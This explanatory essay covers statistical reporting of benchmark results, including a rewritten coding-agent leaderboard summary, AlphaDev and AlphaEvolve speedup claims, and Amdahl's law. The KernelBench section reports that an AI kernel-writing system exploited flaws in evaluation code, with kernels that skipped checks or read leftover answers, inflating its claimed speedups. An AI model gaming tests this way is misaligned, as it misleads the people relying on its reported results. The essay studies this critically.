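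6. Give an interval for the main comparison, and say what it covers and how it was calculated.
7. State the rule that selected the instances, when the authors fixed it, and the reason for every omission. A random choice from a large set is fine. Heiser warns that an arbitrary choice isn't the same thing.
8. Publish a file with the score of every run, and the script that turns the file into the table.

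The last step also protects authors from their own mistakes. *Five ways not to fool yourself* (Harris, 2018) describes using one script to run all of a paper's experiments and another to draw the graphs from the raw data. This prevents errors in copying figures by hand and makes it easy to present the same results in another way. Harris also builds in checks that stop a program from reporting its speed if its output is wrong, because "incorrect algorithms are often fast".

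A leaderboard that accepts new results needs one more rule, because someone could rerun a method until it gets a lucky score. In 1GC-7RC, an entry based on more runs replaces one based on fewer, even if its score is lower.

### The 1GC-7RC summary, rewritten

Kampa and colleagues follow much of this procedure. Coloured cells in their main table mark the tasks with failed runs, and the paper lists the hardware, models and dates. But the last column summarises each agent with a single number. The summary below follows the procedure and is meant to accompany the table of scores on each task.

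> *Seven coding agents on the seven tasks of 1GC-7RC, April 2026.* **Gain** is the unweighted geometric mean of seven ratios, each the agent's mean score on a task divided by the score of the starting script. For bits per byte and squared error, where lower is better, the ratio is inverted. The starting script ran once per task and each agent five times. The means leave out runs without a valid score, and **valid runs** shows how many remain. A **win** or **loss** is a task on which the agent's mean is more than 1% better or worse than the script's score. The **lead** of Opus 4.7 over each other agent has a 95% *t* interval from the seven paired log ratios. The interval reflects differences between tasks and the noise left in the means. It assumes roughly normal log ratios and is not corrected for the six comparisons. The benchmark's designers chose the tasks to cover different fields, not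 at random. Language modelling, both vision tasks and text classification are scored on validation data, and the other three tasks on held-out test data.

| Agent | Gain | Wins / ties / losses | Worst task | Valid runs | Lead of Opus 4.7 over this agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 7 / 0 / 0 | Forecasting, +2.1% | 34 of 35 | – |
| GPT 5.5 | 29.0% | 6 / 1 / 0 | Forecasting, +0.97% | 35 of 35 | 0.9% (−0.7% to 2.6%) |
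| Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 6 / 1 / 0 | Forecasting, +0.8% | 33 of 35 | 1.2% (−1.5% to 3.9%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 6 / 0 / 1 | Forecasting, −1.4% | 34 of 35 | 1.8% (−0.2% to 3.8%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.0% | 6 / 1 / 0 | Forecasting, −0.2% | 35 of 35 | 5.0% (−0.3% to 10.6%) |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 18.9% | 5 / 0 / 2 | Segmentation, −5.2% | 33 of 35 | 9.5% (−0.2% to 20.2%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.8% | 5 / 1 / 1 | Segmentation, −8.5% | 35 of 35 | 10.6% (−0.4% to 22.8%) |

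The published column appears to rank the top four agents, at +0.302, +0.293, +0.287 and +0.281. The new version shows that Opus 4.7 leads the next three by less than 2% on average and that the intervals for all three leads include zero. Three agents made at least one task worse by more than 1%. GPT 5.5's figure covers all of its runs, but Opus 4.7's leaves one out, and GPT 5.5 would come first if failed runs counted against an agent.

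The bottom row shows why the caption has to state the assumptions. Opus 4.7 beat Kimi K2.5 on all seven tasks, yet the interval for its lead extends slightly below zero. Three of the leads are between 15% and 34%, and the other four are between 0.6% and 2.7%. Such uneven leads have a large standard deviation, and because the *t* interval is symmetric, it extends below zero even though none of the leads does. The NeurIPS guidelines warn authors about symmetric error bars on asymmetric data for a similar reason. Winning every task is better evidence that Opus 4.7 leads Kimi K2.5 than the interval is, but the interval is more useful for showing how uncertain the size of the lead is.

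GPT 5.5 usually trained several small models, scored each with the benchmark's own script and then combined them. If an agent makes such choices using the same data that later produce its official score, the score may be a little too high. The published summary doesn't mention this problem. Heiser counts using one dataset for both calibration and evaluation as a benchmarking crime. The benchmark's rules permit it on these four tasks and every agent could do it, so it isn't cheating, but it is unclear how much it helped each agent.

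The new summary needs four more columns than the old one and no new experiments.

### How often authors follow the rules

Nematallah found that most papers at MICRO 2023 didn't name the type of average they used, but gave no count. For language models, the best figures come from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0%, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

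The 16% figure is somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But it would take a very large number of misreadings to turn 16% into a majority. The sample covers only papers that present a new test, so it doesn't show how often papers that present a new method report uncertainty.

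Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to select questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Calculating an interval over questions assumes they are a random sample, so for most of these benchmarks it would be unclear what wider set of questions the interval describes.

*Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) surveyed 672 benchmarks for programming tasks. Only 24.6% document the devices used in the experiments, and only 6.3% document the operating system. Hardware details matter little when the score is the share of correct programs, but running times are almost impossible to interpret without them. The survey also found 205 benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 that did not repeat their experiments, which is 30.5% of all the benchmarks surveyed.

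The problem extends beyond language models. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) checked 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 on microarchitectural side-channel attacks, which steal secrets by observing how a program uses the processor. It found that 92.8% had at least one full flaw from a list of 19. The long list makes this figure sound worse than it is. If each flaw affected only 13% of papers, independently of the others, about 93% of papers would still have at least one. The median is more informative: a typical paper had three full flaws and two partial ones, where the information was incomplete, unclear or scattered.

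An earlier survey, *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), applied an extended version of Heiser's list to papers on defences against computer attacks and found that the crimes were a growing problem even at top conferences. According to Heiser, several venues rejected the study, and one accepted it only after its authors changed "crimes" to "flaws".

### Space, cost and answers by rote

One reason authors leave things out is that papers have page limits. Heiser gives a case in which following the rules is impossible. The licence of lmbench, a collection of small tests for operating systems, forbids publishing partial results, but a complete run produces far too many numbers for a conference paper. For most tables, authors can put a summary in the paper and everything else in an appendix or a file. Harris works this way during development, producing an internal version of each result with more detail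 than the published one. The caption above takes about 200 words, which is a lot for a short paper, but much of it could move to the methods section.

The amount of computing required is a stronger objection. Scoring the AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics cards each, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. Asking for ten times as many runs at that scale is unrealistic. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) also notes that access to commercial language models can be expensive and that providers often limit requests. It recommends ways to choose repeats that give useful estimates of uncertainty at a reasonable cost.

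MLPerf's organizers chose the number of runs by measuring how much training times varied. They settled on five runs for vision tasks, which was enough for 90% of entries from the same system to fall within 5% of each other. For the other tasks they used ten runs, which brought 90% of entries only within 10%, and accepted the lower precision rather than require more runs.

The objection that the procedure takes too much computing applies to only a small part of it. Arrows, formulas, counts of losses and the reasons for choosing the instances need no extra computing. Neither does an interval over instances, because the scores already exist.

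The third objection is that authors fill in checklists by rote. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) answers "No" to the NeurIPS question about error bars, saying that with 9 models and 16 datasets, statistical errors are very likely negligible. But testing more models doesn't make a comparison between two of them more precise. The standard error of an average over 16 datasets is a quarter of the standard deviation between the datasets. That may or may not be small, but the paper already contains the results needed to calculate it.

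The checklist still did some good here, because readers can see that there are no error bars and judge the reason, which is better than an unthinking "Yes". Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues suspect that many researchers add standard deviations, *p*-values or box plots to their averages just to be safe, because designing a sound study is complicated. They also note that papers with negative results are much harder to publish, so authors who report every comparison their method lost may hurt the paper's chances in review.

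Requiring evidence works better than asking researchers to answer questions about their work. Companies that submit results to MLPerf have to upload their code, a description of the system and the log files to a public site, where others review them before publication. In the first round of the inference benchmark, 595 of more than 600 results passed this review. A conference doesn't have the staff to check every paper so closely, but it could ask for the file of scores and the script that produces the main table. A reviewer who doubts the average could then calculate a different one.

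## Checking a headline percentage

Many readers meet a result as one percentage in an abstract, an announcement or a news story, without the table behind it. The laboratory's own page or paper usually contains enough to work out what the figure means. Once a reader has found it, five questions help, in this order:

1. What is it a percentage of, for example running time or speed?
2. What is the baseline, and would anyone still use it?
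3. Which instances does the figure cover, and who chose them?
4. Is it an average or a maximum?
5. Does it describe one part of a system or the whole?

### "Up to 70% faster"

AlphaDev is a Google DeepMind system that learned by trial and error to write very short sorting programs. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, June 2023) announced that AlphaDev's routines made a standard C++ sorting library up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. The paper behind the announcement, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), shows that the 70% speedup was for sequences of five elements.

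The baseline is fair because it is the code the library was already using. The paper's supplement compares the old and new routines for three number types on three processors, which gives nine results for each length. The table summarizes four of the lengths. A negative saving means the new version was slower.

| Elements sorted | Largest time saving | Average of the nine | Smallest time saving |
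|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.6% | 68.3% | 59.1% |
| 16 | 10.8% | 5.4% | −2.1% |
| 1,024 | 4.8% | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| 262,144 | 2.8% | 0.9% | −1.2% |

These percentages are reductions in running time. On an Intel processor, for example, the time for five 32-bit integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds. That is 71% less time, or 3.4 times the speed, so anyone who reads "70% faster" as 1.7 times the speed will underestimate the gain.

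The words "up to" are also misleading here, because the 70% is close to the average for five elements, and five of the nine results are better. The 1.7% is given without an "up to", but it is nearly a maximum. It matches one result, for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor, and only one of the other eight is better. The average saving at that length is about half as large.

The announcement also omits that Mankowitz and colleagues measured slower sorting of decimal (floating-point) numbers on the Intel processor at five of the six lengths from 16 elements up. They found no significant difference at the other length.

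The gains also depend on the order of the data. LLVM, the project that maintains the library, reports them for sorting random integers. During review of the change, one reviewer remarked that the results for four elements were generally poor. Gelmi (2022), one of the AlphaDev researchers, replied in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* that they were very good for random data and bad only when the test sorted the same ordering repeatedly, which lets the processor predict the outcome of each comparison in the old code. Gelmi suspected that such data are not very realistic. That seems right for the extreme case, but the published savings may not hold for data that usually arrive nearly sorted.

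The gain shrinks with length because a long sort spends most of its time splitting the sequence into smaller pieces and calls the short routines only near the end. A later change to the same library improved the splitting step instead. LLVM's *std::sort*, which documents that change, reports up to 50% better performance for numbers and about 10% for other types, such as text.

### A 23% gain that saves 1%

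AlphaEvolve is a later Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by 23%, and that this cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. From these figures, we can estimate the kernel's original share of training time.

The calculation uses Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. Let *T* be the total time before the change, *p* the share of it that the kernel takes, and *s* the kernel's speedup. The rest of the program takes as long as before, so

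$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-p)\,T + \frac{p\,T}{s}$$

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup of the whole program, *S*, and subtracting gives the share of time saved, *r*:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If "23% faster" means a speedup of 1.23×, the kernel's share is

$$p = \frac{r}{1 - 1/s} = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

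Out of every 100 hours of training, the kernel used to take about 5.3 hours and now takes about 4.3.

The 23% may instead be a reduction in running time. Alexander Novikov, one of the developers, told VentureBeat in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that they had optimized the kernel's running time by 23%. If the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% saving matters more. The actual saving could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the kernel's share between 2.7% and 8.0% with a speedup of 1.23×. "About 5%" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but a second digit would be meaningless.

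The table shows how much the whole program gains from the same improvement when the improved part takes a larger share of the time.

| Share of time in the improved part | Total time saved at 1.23× | Total time saved at 10× | Most that any speedup could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 22.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% | 18.7% | 90% | 100% |

Amdahl's law is a special case of the weighted harmonic mean, and Nematallah classifies it as one. The two "jobs" are the improved part, with speedup *s* and weight *p*, and everything else, with speedup 1 and weight 1 − *p*.

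The formula can also be applied to AlphaDev's sorting results. The new routines for three to five elements take roughly 60% less time, and sorting 262,144 elements takes about 0.9% less. If the short routines save as much time within a long sort as they do when tested alone, they would account for only about 1.5% of the long sort's time.

A small percentage of a large whole can be worth more than a large percentage of one part of it. Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is the smallest figure in the announcement, but it applies to all of Google's data centres.

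The same announcement also reports a speedup of up to 32.5% for FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use. This figure is a maximum, and it covers only one part of a model's running time. Without knowing how large that part is, nobody can work out how much a user of the model would gain. According to InfoQ's *AlphaEvolve generally available* (2026), AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the extra data that a database writes while storing and reorganizing what its users save. The 20% applies to one background process, so we can't tell from it how much faster or cheaper Spanner became.

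### Speedups that came from the test

The five questions assume that someone measured the result correctly. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for graphics cards. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch.

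In the accompanying paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench and reported much smaller figures for a typical task.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 10× to 100× | The highest speedups |
| 50× or more | A few operations, such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix |
| 1.52× (median) | The 186 tasks on which the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch |
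| 1.34× (median) | All 250 tasks |

A reader who asked whether the 100× speedup was an average or a maximum would have learned that the average was 1.34×, even before anyone found a fault. The baseline also matters. PyTorch has a built-in compiler that can make programs faster, and on the 50 tasks that involve whole neural networks, the new kernels ran at a median of only 0.92 times the speed of the compiled versions.

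Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user who ran the published kernels measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the discrepancy to a subtle error in Sakana's code. He added that Sakana should have been suspicious when its two benchmark runs gave wildly different results. Readers could have noticed this difference without a graphics card, because both results were available.

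Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found flaws in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid some of the checks. In a statement reprinted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized, said it had made its tests more robust and promised a revised paper.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes several ways a kernel can pass a test without doing the calculation. A kernel that does nothing may pass if the test reads the result from memory that still holds the correct answer. A model may also write a CUDA kernel, never call it, and let an existing library do the calculation. A system that tries many kernels and keeps the fastest will tend to select these faulty ones, because a kernel that does nothing is very fast.

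The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13× for a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49×. Some of the invalid kernels had apparent speedups of 50× to 120×.

These averages don't correct the earlier medians, because the system and the set of tasks had changed. The new paper also blames the design of KernelBench's tasks. Some had needlessly slow PyTorch baselines, and others had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could pass as a rounding error. The paper mentions that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had found problems with about 40 of the 250 tasks. If the exclusion also removed about 40 of the 200, and if both averages are arithmetic means, the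 removed tasks averaged

$$\frac{200 \times 3.13 - 160 \times 1.49}{40} \approx 9.7$$

A fifth of the tasks would then have supplied more than 60% of the total.

Sakana's new benchmark tests each kernel with different input sizes and starting values and times it in more than one way. It includes the calculations for training a network as well as for running it. The largest speedup the revised paper reports for individual operations on this benchmark is 2.5×. Sakana AI's web page with the same name as the paper now carries the revised abstract, which contains no speedup figure.

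*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked as correct and checked it for tricks, moving on to the next fastest if it failed. The comparison still isn't exact, because Sakana measured its speedups against an older version of PyTorch and with a different timing method.

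### Headlines and full results in 2026

*AutoKernel* (2026) gives average speedups of 2.3×, 3.12× and 1.32× for three rival kernel-writing systems. These averages can't be used to rank the systems, because an average speedup depends on the tasks, the baseline and the kind of mean, and at least one of the three writes kernels for a different programming system from the others.

A reported speedup can depend heavily on the baseline, even within one announcement. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports two average speedups on the same 100 KernelBench tasks, 2.02× over the kernels from its own earlier versions and 1.56× over a default PyTorch baseline. If both are geometric means, the earlier kernels ran on average at 1.56/2.02, or 77%, of the default baseline's speed, so part of the 2.02× speedup only brought the kernels up to that baseline.

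*Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for writing kernels for Intel graphics cards, reports enough detail to compare its best result with the rest. In one family of kernels, its best speedup is 23× over the faster of ordinary and compiled PyTorch, a stricter baseline than ordinary PyTorch alone. Nine kernels are more than five times as fast as that baseline, but most are close to it. "Up to 23× faster" would be a truthful headline, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about the speedup to expect from another kernel.

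One of the Xe-Forge kernels appears to exceed the "roofline", an estimate of the most calculations the hardware can do per second. After the Sakana case, such a result deserves a closer look. The paper attributes it to merging several steps and using a better algorithm. This is plausible, because a kernel that needs fewer calculations will appear to exceed the roofline if the benchmark calculates its speed using the original number.

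### Two tables with the same average

Sometimes the average is the only published result. Suppose two papers each report that a new method makes five programs 20% faster on average. The invented results below show the change in speed for each program.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | +18% | +120% |
| Program 2 | +19% | +5% |
| Program 3 | +20% | −5% |
| Program 4 | +21% | −8% |
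| Program 5 | +22% | −12% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **+20%** | **+20%** |
| Median | +20% | −5% |
| Geometric mean | +20.0% | +12.2% |
| Programs that became faster | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Total time saved, if all programs first took equally long | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 95% *t* interval for the mean | +18% to +22% | −50% to +90% |

If a paper reports a gain of "20% on average over five programs", the five gains add up to 100 points, so at least one program gained 20% or more. No program can lose more than 100% of its speed, so no gain can exceed 500%. Anywhere from zero to four programs could have slowed down. A reader can't work out any of the rows below the arithmetic mean from this figure.

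One more number helps a lot. If the paper also gives the largest gain, and the average is an arithmetic mean over *n* instances, the average of the others is

$$\frac{n \times \text{average} - \text{maximum}}{n - 1}$$

For Paper A, this is (100 − 22)/4, or 19.5%. For Paper B, it is (100 − 120)/4, or −5%, so at least one program must have become slower, though the paper never mentions a slowdown.

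Paper B could also truthfully report that its method makes programs 62.5% faster on average "where it helps", which is on two of the five. Those two gains total 125 percentage points, but the changes across all five programs total only 100, so the other three lost 25 points between them, an average slowdown of 8.3%. This subtraction doesn't work with medians, so readers can't use Sakana's medians of 1.52× for successful tasks and 1.34× for all tasks to work out how slow the other 64 kernels were.
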